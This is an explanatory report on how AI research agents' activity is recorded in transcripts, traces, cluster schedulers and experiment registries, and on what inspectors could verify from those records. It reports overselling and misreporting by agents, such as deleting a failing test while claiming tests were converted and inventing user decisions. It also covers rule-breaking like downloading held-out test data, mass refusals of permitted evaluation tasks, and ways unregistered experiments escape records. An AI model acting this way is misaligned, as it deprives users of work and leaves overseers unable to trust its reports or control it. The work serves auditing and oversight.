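# What agent framework records show about automated AI research, and what they miss

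## How a research agent works and where its activity is recorded

An AI research agent is a language model that carries out research tasks on a computer. It reads papers, edits code, starts experiments and interprets the results. The model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the agent framework or scaffolding, gives it tools, runs the actions it requests and returns the results. Because these requests pass through the framework, the framework can record the work in readable words and code. Lower-level software also keeps records. The operating system can log which programs ran. The scheduler that assigns jobs to machines in a computing cluster logs which jobs ran where, and monitoring software logs how heavily the accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs) were used.

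Engineers keep most of these records for debugging and billing, but the records would also interest an inspector, meaning an outside party who checks whether a developer (the company that builds the AI systems) keeps to agreed limits on AI research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues ways to check such limits, including records that companies would hand over on request. Whether research breaks a limit depends on the content of the work. Experiments on a forbidden training method and a permitted one can occupy the same chip for the same twenty minutes, and Scher doubts that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be simple to enforce by classifying what chips do. An agent's record could show what the agent tried and what reason it gave. Scher also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the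 time any agreement takes force, so much of the evidence would be in records of this kind. But the developer usually writes and runs the software that keeps them, so an inspector would have to ask whether anyone has altered the record since the software wrote it (integrity) and whether everything that should be in the record got there (completeness).

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, explains how the agent loop works in Codex, the company's agent for software work. A research agent can run on the same loop with a few more tools.

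The framework first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model takes this prompt as its context and generates a reply. The reply is either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something outside the model, such as run a command, edit a file or start an experiment. For example, a call to Codex's shell tool, which runs typed commands, includes the tool's name, the command, the folder to run it in and a call identifier. The framework runs the command and adds the output to the prompt under the same identifier, so that a reader can later match each output to its request. It then sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final message to the user. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that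 happens.

Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the prompt is also a chronological log of the run so far. If the permissions or the working folder change during the run, Codex, where possible, appends a message about the change and leaves the earlier messages as they were. The log is a by-product of a design meant to save computation, since the model server can reuse its earlier computation only when the beginning of the prompt stays the same.

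This record is also temporary. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the list of messages with a shorter one. Part of the shorter list is an encrypted block that a human reader cannot open. The model's reasoning likewise arrives as a readable summary plus encrypted content that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Anyone who wants the whole run must save the messages as they arrive, and even then may have only a summary of the reasoning. If the developer under inspection also serves the model, it presumably holds the decryption key too.

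Which computer keeps a copy depends on settings. Codex sends the full history with every request, and OpenAI lets some customers choose to have its servers retain none of their data. The only copy could then be on the framework's side.

### Sandboxes, sub-agents and the cluster

Frameworks commonly run an agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment (usually a container or a virtual machine) that limits which files and networks the code can reach. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, each task in the cloud version of Codex gets its own sandbox, preloaded with a copy of the user's code, and a user can run several tasks in parallel.

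A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. In the command-line version of Codex that Bolin describes, it covers only the built-in shell tool. Tools that a user connects from other servers run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. The framework also has less complete records of these tools. It holds the request sent to the tool and the reply, but not what happened in between, because that took place in someone else's software.

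Larger projects use several agents, and an agent framework called an orchestrator coordinates them. In a common design, a lead agent breaks a question into parts and starts a sub-agent for each part, much as it would call any other tool. Each sub-agent runs its own loop with its own context and sends back a report. The lead agent's context then contains the report but not the forty or so steps that may have produced it. To reconstruct the work, a reader also needs the sub-agents' records and a way to tell which sub-agent answered which request.

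Experiments often run outside the sandbox, because the GPUs sit in a shared cluster. A job scheduler such as Slurm controls where and when each job runs. The agent writes and submits a short batch script that names the program to run and the resources it needs, and Slurm returns a job number. The job waits in a queue, runs on another machine and writes its output to a file, which the agent reads afterwards. In some set-ups the sandbox has its own GPU, so the agent can start an experiment with an ordinary command. If the sandbox is itself a job on the cluster, the scheduler may then hold a single entry for the whole session, however many experiments the agent ran inside it.

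### Transcripts, traces and experiment records

The simplest record of an agent run is the transcript, which lists the instructions, the model's messages, the tool calls and the tool outputs in order. Both people and other language models can read it from top to bottom.

A trace holds the same run as a set of nested, timed steps called spans. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software, explains the structure in *Traces*. Each span has a name, a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its trace. Every span except the first also has the identifier of its parent, the step that gave rise to it. A program can use these fields to rebuild the tree of steps and show, for instance, that the lead agent called a sub-agent, which called the shell twice. For calls to agents, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and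 framework spans* provides a span type, `invoke_agent`, with fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for the conversation it took part in.

Jobs that wait in a queue fit badly into a trace's tree structure because nobody can predict when they will start. OpenTelemetry handles this by giving the later work its own trace and connecting it to the original with a span link. An inspector would most want to see the connection between an agent's decision to run an experiment and the experiment itself, but links are optional, so the trace records that connection only if a programmer added one.

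An experiment record lists one experiment's code version, settings, parent (the earlier experiment it builds on), compute use and result. It is far shorter than a transcript and easier to search, but a person or program has to decide which commands count as experiments and write the entries.

A framework can log much more than tool calls. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logger that wraps the functions in an agent's program. Whenever the program calls one of those functions, the logger writes a start entry, then a second entry for completion or error, with the duration and a summary of the result. It also records the model's prompts and replies, any text the model marks as reasoning, web requests, database queries and file access. Every entry includes a timestamp and the identifiers of its trace and span.

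AgentTrace's log files are append-only, meaning the logger adds lines at the end and does not rewrite old ones, though this does not stop the machine's owner from editing the files. AlSayyad and colleagues designed the logger so that its own failures never stop the agent. This is sensible for a product, but it means an agent can finish its work normally and leave an inspector with an incomplete log. The paper describes a design and does not measure how much the logger misses.

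### What a tool-call record contains

OpenTelemetry has been drafting a vocabulary for AI systems that different frameworks could share. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies a span called `execute_tool` for each tool call. It lists eight fields for this span, in addition to the times and identifiers that every span has.

| Field | What it holds | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
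| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The kind of step, here `execute_tool` | Required |
| `error.type` | The class of error | Required if the step failed |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | The tool's name, such as `shell` | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | The identifier that joins request and output | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | Whether the tool is a function, an extension or a data store | Recommended if available |
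| `gen_ai.tool.description` | A short description of the tool | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | What the model asked the tool to do | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | What the tool returned | Opt-in |

The last two fields hold the content, and both are off by default, as are the model's instructions and the messages it receives and produces. The conventions explain that such text is bulky, often contains private data, and may be subject to regulations on who can keep it. They describe two alternatives. A company can put the content directly on the spans, which suits testing, or store it elsewhere and leave a reference on the span, which suits live systems and allows separate access controls. With the second option, an inspector could receive a complete trace but have no permission to open the store that holds the content.

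The conventions also allow software to truncate messages, and they provide for a hook, which is the company's own code that can change content before the framework records it, for example to remove passwords and personal details. A record that passed through such a hook could differ from the model's actual input or output even if nobody altered the record after it was written.

Coverage also depends on the programmer. Application code often runs tools directly, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for tool calls that automatic instrumentation does not cover. Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that agent steps in general leave no span unless the framework or an added component emits one.

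None of this is a settled standard. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page, sends readers to a separate repository for the AI conventions. Wang dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on August 21 the new repository was still labeled "Development" and had no official release. The field list above comes from the text shortly before the move, and the names keep changing. A version history by the database company Greptime (2026) shows changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.41 added a span for whole workflows and made the tool's name a required part of the span's name. Older software should keep emitting the older version by default, so an inspector comparing two developers, or one developer across two years, would have to do some translation between versions.

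### One experiment in four logs

The following example is invented. An orchestrator asks a sub-agent whether a learning-rate schedule from a recent paper would improve a small test model. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model, and a schedule varies it over the run.)

At 14:02 the agent opens the paper with a file-reading tool. At 14:06 it edits four lines of the training script, `train.py`. At 14:09 it uses the shell to submit a batch script, `run.sh`, and receives job number 48213. It then runs a command that waits for the job to end. The job starts at 14:12 and occupies one GPU for 20 minutes, a third of a GPU-hour. At 14:33 the agent runs a command that extracts the final loss, a measure of prediction error, from the output file. The loss is 3.41, compared with 3.46 for the unedited script, and the agent recommends a longer run.

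| Layer | What it would store | Who normally writes the software | Who normally runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The task, the paper's text, the edit, the commands, the loss of 3.41, the agent's stated reasons | The developer, sometimes starting from outside code | The developer |
| Operating system | With auditing on: programs started, files opened, network connections, times, user accounts | Linux contributors and distributors | The developer or its cloud provider |
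| Job scheduler | Job 48213: user, submit command, folder, one GPU, 20 minutes, exit code | For Slurm, the company SchedMD and other contributors | The developer's cluster team or a cloud provider |
| Accelerator log | One GPU's utilisation, power draw and memory traffic from 14:12 to 14:32 | Largely the chip maker | Whoever operates the data centre |

The framework's row assumes that the developer saves full content. With OpenTelemetry's defaults, the trace would record the agent's five tool calls as five spans (one file read, one file edit and three shell commands), each with its times and identifiers, but it would omit the four changed lines and the loss. The submission would look trivial because the submit command finishes in a moment, and the 20 minutes of GPU time would appear only as a shell command that took a while.

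Even the full transcript doesn't show everything a command did. When the agent asked the cluster to run `train.py`, the framework recorded the request and whatever text came back. The script may also have read other data, saved a copy of the model or started further programs, but none of that appears in the transcript unless the script printed it or the agent went looking. The operating system can log these actions because programs must go through its core, the kernel, to open files and use the network. For the 20-minute test, that means logging on the cluster machine as well as in the agent's sandbox. AgentSight, a recorder that works at this level, matches kernel events with the model's prompts. Without the prompts, an operating-system log would show that a process opened `train.py` but nothing about a learning-rate schedule.

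The scheduler's entry is useful but limited. The manual for `sacct`, the Slurm command that displays these entries, lists fields for the job's name, the user, the full submit command, the working folder, the resources, the start and end times and the exit code. The job's name is whatever the submitter typed. Slurm stores the batch script only if an administrator has turned that on. In this example the script is `run.sh`, which only calls `train.py`, so even with the script stored, the entry would lack the four lines that define the experiment. Slurm also has commands that can change a job's comment and one of its exit codes after the job ends. If a job is requeued and runs again, `sacct` shows only the latest run unless the reader asks for duplicates.

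The accelerator log shows the least about the agent's purpose, because the old learning-rate schedule and the new one would produce almost the same curve of power and memory traffic. It does provide a measure of physical work that doesn't come from the agent's own account.

An inspector could check these records against each other. The job number in the agent's transcript should match an entry in the scheduler, and the scheduler's machine name and times should match activity on a particular GPU. A busy GPU with no scheduled job, or a job with no transcript, would be worth asking about. These checks are harder on some clusters, such as one where fifty agents submit jobs under one user account. The scheduler's user field will not show which of them ran job 48213, so the inspector has to rely on the job number, folder and times.

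It helps somewhat that outsiders wrote the lower layers. Slurm's source code is public, so an inspector could compare the installed copy with the published one. That is harder with a framework that the developer wrote for itself and changes every week. But the developer's administrators still choose Slurm's settings, and by default the machine's administrator account can read and write its accounting file. A second party is involved mainly when the developer rents its machines, because the cloud provider then runs the physical hosts and may hold usage and power records that the developer cannot edit.

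## RSI-Master: an experiment registry built for research agents

In *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the tool that agents use to launch training also creates the experiment record, so nobody has to write it separately. The agents do post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into one that can follow instructions, write code or use tools. They get a base model, a target skill and 12 hours. They look for training data, train the model, test the result and try again.

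The system has three kinds of agent. A Main Agent plans the research and assigns tasks but runs no experiments. Workers each take one research direction and run experiments, and Reviewers check the Workers' conclusions against the evidence. All three share a software layer called Experiment OS, which has a set of permitted tools and a store of records. Du and colleagues built it to stop agents from raising their scores by breaking the rules of benchmarks (standard tests), and from settling too early on one training strategy. They did not build it for outside inspectors.

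### What Experiment OS records

The tool inventory lists 31 core tools and 22 connectors for searching outside sources such as dataset libraries and code repositories, though some are optional and not every run had all of them. Each action must follow a fixed form that specifies its operation type, the inputs it needs and the records it creates. Du and colleagues call each executed action an event and name four types of event.

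A Worker registers data by adding a dataset and its description to a shared pool. The tool can also copy the file and record its hash, a short fingerprint of the contents that would reveal any later change. A Worker submits an experiment with a single call that queues both training and evaluation. Because that work finishes later, a separate event synchronises results by looking for completed results on disk and updating the shared records to match. Finally, a Reviewer submits a review, a structured report that the software links to the experiment.

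Each experiment's record has four parts, which Du and colleagues write as *z* = (θ_in, *a*, θ_out, *e*). θ_in is the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) from which the experiment started, and θ_out is the checkpoint it produced. The action *a* includes the registered data and the training configuration. The evidence *e* holds the test results, any analysis and, later, the Reviewer's findings. The records form an experiment graph, in which an edge connects two experiments if the later one continued from the earlier one's checkpoint. A reader can therefore trace any model back to the base model.

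The store is append-only in the sense that events can add records and edges or update the evidence field, but cannot remove a record. Du and colleagues do not say whether the store keeps earlier versions of the evidence. They also do not describe signatures or an external copy that would let someone outside the project confirm that nobody had edited the underlying files. As with AgentTrace's log files, the rule restricts the agents that use the tools, but may not restrict the people who own the machine.

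Some of the optional tools record reasons. One keeps the Main Agent's research claims and decisions, with a revision history. Others store a prediction and later an assessment of how it turned out. If the Main Agent overrides the rejection of a proposed experiment, another tool records the exception, which covers only that exact experiment and expires after a set time. An inspector would learn more about why an experiment went ahead from these entries than from OpenTelemetry's tool-call fields.

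In the last two fifths of the RSI-Master runs, the agents made about 6,400 tool calls, 650 of which launched training. Du and colleagues could count these calls from the tool logs and see, for example, that the agents used more of them to compare checkpoints towards the end. They could not do this for the rival systems they tested, because those systems did not provide comparable logs.

### Tracing one improvement back

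One of the paper's case studies concerns BFCL, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. During one stage of a run, the score rose from 0.187 to 0.604.

The 0.604 result comes from experiment `exp_0023`, whose record should give the training data, settings, starting checkpoint and test results. The experiment aimed to balance the training data with multi-turn conversations in which the right response is to call no function. Readers can follow edges from it back through the parent checkpoints. The case study also mentions `exp_0019`, a failed attempt to teach the model when to abstain, and `worker_0020`, a Worker launched to find out why the model did badly in multi-turn conversations. Earlier experiments tested output format, multi-turn data, the share of no-call examples and training length in parallel.

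The experiment graph leaves out some of this history because its edges show only which checkpoint an experiment inherited. If `exp_0023` took a lesson from `exp_0019` but not its weights, no edge connects them. A second graph, the research graph, has Workers and Reviewers as nodes. Its edges show which earlier investigations informed a Worker and which Workers a review covered. A reader would need this graph and the agents' own reports to find out why the research changed direction.

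The climb to 0.604 on BFCL was not a gain over the starting model, which scores 64.00 out of 100 in the paper's main comparison. RSI-Master's final model scores 64.50 there. Du and colleagues warn that scores in the case studies belong to one stage and do not match the overall results. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which describes another post-training system, reports a BFCL score of 0.00 for the same 4-billion-parameter base model, presumably because of a different prompt format or way of extracting answers. A record that held only the score would therefore be close to useless for comparing two developers.

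### Questions that a plain log leaves open

A full chronological log may contain most of the same facts, but a reader has to find them and join them up.

| Research question | In the registry | In a plain log |
|---|---|---|
| Which model did this one start from? | An edge in the experiment graph | Match file paths across commands and check that nothing overwrote the file |
| Which experiments used this dataset? | The registered data in each record | Search every command and script for the file |
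| How many attempts came before the reported score? | Count the records, including failures | Decide which commands were experiments, then count |
| Which agent ran it? | The owner field | Work back through the sub-agents' logs |
| Did a reviewer dispute the result? | The review and the integrity status | Look for later messages about it |
| Does this model descend from an experiment that broke the rules? | Follow the edges back to any flagged record | Repeat all of the above for each ancestor |

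The last question could matter a great deal under an agreement that banned a training method, because an inspector who found a forbidden experiment would want to know which later models had inherited its weights.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested whether structure of this kind helps an auditor. Their system for scientific research saves each query with its report and a snapshot of the code. They took 50 claims from its final report on a star-classification task, and 50 from each of two other systems that had done the same task. Kosmos left notebooks and transcripts, and a coding agent left a working folder with chronological logs. The researchers altered 25 claims from each system to make its results look better than they were, then asked an AI auditor to find the false claims.

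On DiscoveryAgent's records, the strongest auditor scored 0.965 on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors the auditor found with the share of its accusations that were right. It did worse on the other two systems' records, and weaker auditors' scores fell further. With only the report, it scored 0.268 on DiscoveryAgent's claims. One falsified report from the coding agent omitted a warning that the agent had used the same data both to choose its model and to grade it. The evidence was in the log, but it was scattered across separate experiments, and all three audits missed it. The three systems differ in more than their record-keeping, and Queen and colleagues designed the one that scored best, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. I find the missed warning more persuasive than the averages alone, because the audits failed even though the log was complete.

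In the same project, DiscoveryAgent violated its instructions by downloading held-out test data while building a protein-prediction model. An audit agent later traced some stored predictions back to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The team restored the state saved at the end of round 5, tightened the sandbox and reran the later rounds.

### Rebuilding the graph from logs

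If a developer kept only chronological logs, software may be able to recover part of this structure afterwards. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that turns logs into provenance graphs, which show where each piece of data came from and what used it. The nodes are tool calls and their inputs and outputs, such as files and returned values.

The program first collects identifying strings from each output, such as file names, web addresses and storage identifiers. If one of these strings appears in the arguments of a later call, the program draws an edge from the output to that call. It then looks for weaker signs, such as shared column names or search terms, and keeps these as candidate edges. A language model can propose corrections to the draft graph, and the program accepts only those that follow the time order and the graph's format. The program keeps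 exact matches, candidates and the model's edits distinguishable, so a reader can see which edges rest on a guess.

Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on a physics problem about a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The log presents the calculations as a long list, while the graph shows several independent quantities feeding into one intermediate constant, which feeds two energy calculations and then the final answer.

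It is not yet clear how accurate such graphs are. Wu and colleagues marked 234 correct edges by hand in ten logs and call the early results promising, but they give no figures for them. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) uses a similar matching method and defines its edges as evidence that a value reappeared, not that one step depended on another.

Model training is a hard case for string matching. The AutoTrainess instructions require the agent to export each trained model to the same folder, `final_model/`. After ten rounds, AgentTrails' basic rule could connect an evaluation to all ten models, while the rule in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* would connect it to none, because it uses only strings that occur in a single output. Experiment OS avoids the problem by recording the starting checkpoint as part of the experiment.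 *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues more generally that systems should directly record the ancestry of files and the evidence for each claim.

### Who sets the owner and the integrity status

Every experiment in Experiment OS has exactly one owner, the Worker that submitted it. The owner field also controls access, since a Reviewer sees the experiments of the Workers it has to review. But an owner such as `worker_0020` is a software agent, and the field does not record which person or team started the run, which an inspector would also want to know.

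The integrity status is either accepted or flagged, and only an accepted checkpoint can become the run's final result. Du and colleagues refer to their audit procedure for the meaning of the flag. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6, examines the original instructions, tool-call logs, datasets, checkpoint ancestry, evaluation settings and reported scores, and human experts then recheck every violation it identifies. The paper does not describe a similar recheck of all the experiments Codex passed, or report how often the experts and Codex agreed. It also leaves unclear which program or agent sets the flag during a run.

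The audit uses twelve categories of violation, including training on test questions, altering the scoring code and reporting only the best of several repeated tests. In one case, a rival system, Kimi Agent Swarm, was trying to improve a base model's medical answers. It blended several of its own checkpoints, then mixed in the official instruction-tuned version of the model and chose a blend with 20% of the official weights. Including those weights was the violation, but from the score alone the result would have looked like successful research. Kimi Agent Swarm did not use Experiment OS, so the auditors had to establish where the model's weights came from without it.

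Under the audit rules, auditors must also distinguish "not found after a full inspection" from "not found after a partial inspection" and "unknown", and they may not count the last two as clean. Outside inspectors would need the same distinction, but in this case the people who built the system also wrote the rules and ran the audit.

### Forced records and logs that agents are told to write

A developer can get a log with much less effort by asking the agent to write one. Trehan and Chopra (2026) did this in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, across four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper. They told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add an entry to a log folder for each session. Each entry had to cover the work completed, the technical decisions and the reasons for them, and the exact names of files created or changed. They also told the agent not to delete,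 overwrite or summarise earlier entries.

An entry like this could explain a decision better than a form with fixed fields, but it depends on the agent following the instruction. Trehan and Chopra saw their agents ignore other explicit instructions, for example by installing outdated libraries. The agents also reported success after obvious failures. This problem got worse when an evaluating agent read the reports written during the experiment instead of the raw output, so Trehan and Chopra recommend checking raw logs and data.

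In one attempt, the agent was supposed to build a planner that searches a tree of possible actions. Training ran too slowly, so the agent switched to a simpler method but kept the name "Stochastic-DTS", where DTS stands for differentiable tree search. An evaluating agent noticed the mismatch. Someone searching the files by method name would have misidentified the experiment. Trehan and Chopra did not measure the accuracy of the session logs, and they used models from 2025, so current agents may do better.

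In a larger comparison, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, checked agents' final messages against the tool calls recorded by the framework in 5,851 sessions of ordinary coding work. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven. This is partly because the messages were short, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical message made four claims. But some claims had no support in the record. One agent reported that all tests had passed when its commands had searched the test files but not run them. When agents departed from their plans, their final messages tended to resemble the plan more than the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not give a reliable rate of unsupported claims because their AI judge agreed poorly with human labels. A research log written from the same agent's account could have the same faults,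 though the study examined final messages rather than research logs.

AutoTrainess requires the agent to fill in a template after each round, with fields for the motivation, method, training settings, evaluation command, exact result and next step. The template makes entries easier to compare, but the agent still types them into an ordinary text file, and the published instructions include no software check that every round has an entry.

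Records can also help the agents. When Yu and colleagues removed the logging and planning instructions, the score on one base model fell from 32.6 to 24.1. Without Experiment OS, RSI-Master's average over seven benchmarks fell from 54.49 to 46.69. Both changes removed more than the records, so we can't attribute the full drops to the loss of records. Still, a developer may want a registry for its own purposes, which would make it easier for an inspector to ask for one.

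Even an enforced record contains some text that the agent chose. Experiment OS can require a Worker to register its dataset, but the Worker writes the description, so a dataset labelled "school maths problems" could contain test questions. An inspector could check the file's contents if the tool kept a copy.

### Work outside the registered tools

If a Worker also has an ordinary shell and access to a GPU, it can run `python train.py`, wait 20 minutes and read the result without using any Experiment OS tools. Experiment OS then creates no event, unless someone has built one for shell commands. The transcript may show the command, and an operating-system recorder such as AgentSight could log the process.

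An inspector may be able to detect an unregistered experiment later, depending on how the agent uses the result. If the agent continues training from the unregistered checkpoint, the next record will have a starting point that no recorded experiment produced, and the inspector can ask where it came from. If the agent only learns that a certain learning rate works better, it can submit a new experiment with that setting, and the graph will look complete. An agreement that limits research may be concerned with this kind of knowledge.

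Data preparation may be such a gap in RSI-Master. The agents clean and transform data with code, but the published inventory lists no core tool for running it. The registry can hold the finished dataset and whatever the agent writes about its origin, but the cleaning and transformation presumably run elsewhere.

Du and colleagues also gave Experiment OS to two general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The share of submissions with at least one violation fell from 8.2% to 4.7% for Claude Code and from 32.9% to 10.5% for Codex. The audit found no violations for the full RSI-Master system. Du and colleagues do not explain how the remaining violations happened. Some agents may have bypassed the registered tools, and others may have used them to register contaminated data, for instance. Either way, the auditors needed evidence from outside the registry to find the violations it did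 not prevent. Their rules call for evidence such as the requests sent to the model during testing and the changes made to the scoring code.

A developer could close much of the gap by removing the agents' shell access to GPUs and letting only the registry start training jobs. The developer's staff could still start jobs in other ways. An inspector could look for those jobs by comparing the registry with the cluster scheduler's list, but would miss jobs run inside a sandbox that has its own GPU if the scheduler lists the whole sandbox as a single job.

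## Studies that read agent transcripts in bulk

Most agents run without anything like Experiment OS, so their developers have transcripts but no registry. An inspector with 100,000 transcripts could not read them all, so language models would have to do much of the reading. Researchers have tried this on several collections. None consists of automated AI research, though one, from staff at an organisation that tests AI models, comes fairly close.

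### Refusals and tool faults in 6,390 test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, usually reports a model's pass rate, the share of tasks it solves at least once in a set number of attempts. UK AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) examines the transcripts behind one set of pass rates. Researchers ran nine models on 71 cybersecurity puzzles, ten times each, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of them over 10,000 words long. In each puzzle, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, and enter it with a submit tool. The puzzles were test tasks with known answers, not AI research, and the models date from February 2024 to May 2025.

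The researchers read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks and noted anything odd. They then wrote programs to count messages and tool calls and to search for fixed phrases. To find meanings that a phrase search would miss, they gave GPT-4.1 a statement, such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided", and asked whether a message contained it or an equivalent. They gave it one message at a time because it had been less reliable on whole transcripts. They ran these scans on a subset of tasks and spot-checked the answers, but did not calculate an error rate.

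The most serious problem was refusals by a model that UK AISI calls B4. About 30% of its transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically sent these refusals through the submit tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The phrase search found refusals in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from another model, B5. A warning about the developer's usage policy appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts. The pass rate had counted B4's refusals as failures to solve the puzzle, and these runs don't show how many puzzles B4 would have solved if it had not refused.

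The instructions told agents to call a tool at every turn, but three models did so in fewer than 75% of their messages, and UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports rates below 50% for two agents. Almost all the calls were well formed, so the low rates came from messages with no call. After each of these messages, the framework inserted a prompt to continue, which took up room in the context. On unsolved tasks, the same three models often declared the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. UK AISI thinks different prompts might have raised the tool-call rates.

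B5, one of the newest models in the study, refused less than B4 and rarely gave up, but it wrote very little. More than 75% of its commentary messages were empty, so an inspector would have to work out from its commands what it was trying to do.

### Estimating time saved

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has used transcripts to estimate how much AI speeds people up. It previously ran a randomised trial in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that method is now unreliable. Some developers stayed out of the follow-up trial, or kept certain work out of it, because they expected AI to speed up the work. Many also run several agents at once, so the time each task takes is less informative than it used to be.

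In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), Amy Deng tested transcripts as a cheaper substitute. The sample was 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and each day, Deng calculated:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

The time with AI is the number of ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. A window counts once, even if the person was working with several agents. The time without AI is an estimate made with language models. GPT-4o summarised the agent's turns but kept the code changes in full. GPT-5 then classified each request as successful or not and estimated how long an experienced engineer familiar with the project would need to produce the same output. Failed requests, abandoned work and time spent setting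 up agents counted as zero.

The factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. Deng treats them as a soft upper bound and believes the real gain in productivity is substantially lower. One reason is that people use agents for work they would otherwise skip. In a sample of eight code contributions by one staff member, 3.5 would not have happened without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated hours. The transcripts also leave out everything people do without agents. Someone who codes four times faster for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times faster overall. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, partly because finishing tasks faster is not the same as getting more worthwhile work done.

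The estimates also lean high. Deng compared GPT-5's answers with 34 human estimates. They were usually within a factor of two or three, and most of the errors were too high. GPT-5 tended to assume that a task had succeeded if the user left without complaining. It read each session alone, so it didn't account for later sessions that undid the work. When several staff members estimated their own speed-up over a few days, every answer was below the estimate from the transcripts.

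Deng thinks the method can still help distinguish a speed-up of 1x from 10x or 100x. That would help an inspector detect a sudden tenfold acceleration in research, but it would be little help in enforcing an agreement that allowed a doubling and banned a quadrupling.

The denominator, time with AI, would be a bigger problem in automated research because it counts only the time a person spends typing. The staff member with the highest factor, 11.6, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. One session with two typed messages had a factor of 196. If an orchestrator worked for a week on a single instruction, the time with AI would be ten minutes and the factor would be enormous, whether or not the research was good.

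In 2026, the research group Epoch AI adapted the method to code changes merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository. Three models estimated how long each change would have taken without assistance. They ranked the changes by size very similarly, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with more than 24 hours' worth of estimated work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. Epoch AI also considers its figures an upper bound. The trend is probably more reliable than the level, since a model that consistently overestimates would inflate the figures for both years. Anthropic's index of how much AI research is led by AI relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so uncertainty about scale could matter there too.

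### False claims next to contrary evidence

Transcripts can also show whether an agent described its own work accurately. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, which makes software for reading transcripts. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own staff and systems. Among other behaviours, Zhang measured overselling, where an agent leads the user to believe its work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports.

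The judge, Claude Opus 5, followed a long written rubric. It first collected the agent's claims, such as "all tests pass", then checked them against the tool outputs and the agent's reasoning. A claim counted as overselling if that evidence contradicted it, or if the agent claimed to have checked something it hadn't. An admission elsewhere in the same message excused the claim only if it named the specific gap. A case counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

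In one session, an agent had to convert a set of integration tests. One test kept failing, so the agent deleted it. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but its summary to the user listed "Integration Tests Converted ✅". The transcript therefore showed both that the claim was false and that the agent knew it.

The rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an agent that was supposed to interview a user about product decisions and save the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen calls returned an empty reply. After each one, the agent attributed a choice to the user in its reasoning. It wrote these choices into a file under the heading "Implementation Decisions" and committed it to the project. The user, who had not seen any of the questions, asked where the answers had come from. Anyone who read only the file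 would have taken the decisions as genuine, but the tool outputs showed that the user had never answered. The case supports Trehan and Chopra's advice to check the raw logs.

Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions but only 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions, or about 1% of the combined total. The two collections differed in users, tasks and models, and the study can't separate their effects. The true rate of severe cases may be higher, because the judge's rubric required strong evidence for a severe rating. Zhang also found omissions harder to catch than false statements, since proving that an agent never ran a review means checking the entire transcript.

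### The case for reading logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a benchmark score alone cannot support the conclusions people draw from it. The score may not reflect the agent's ability if the agent found the answers online or the test was broken. A capable agent may still do badly in ordinary use. It may also take dangerous actions to reach the right result, and a passing score would not show this.

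Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, which tests agents as airline customer-service representatives. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then read the logs and judged whether the agent's answer should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities. When the researchers removed these tasks, the share of tasks that an agent got right in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models.

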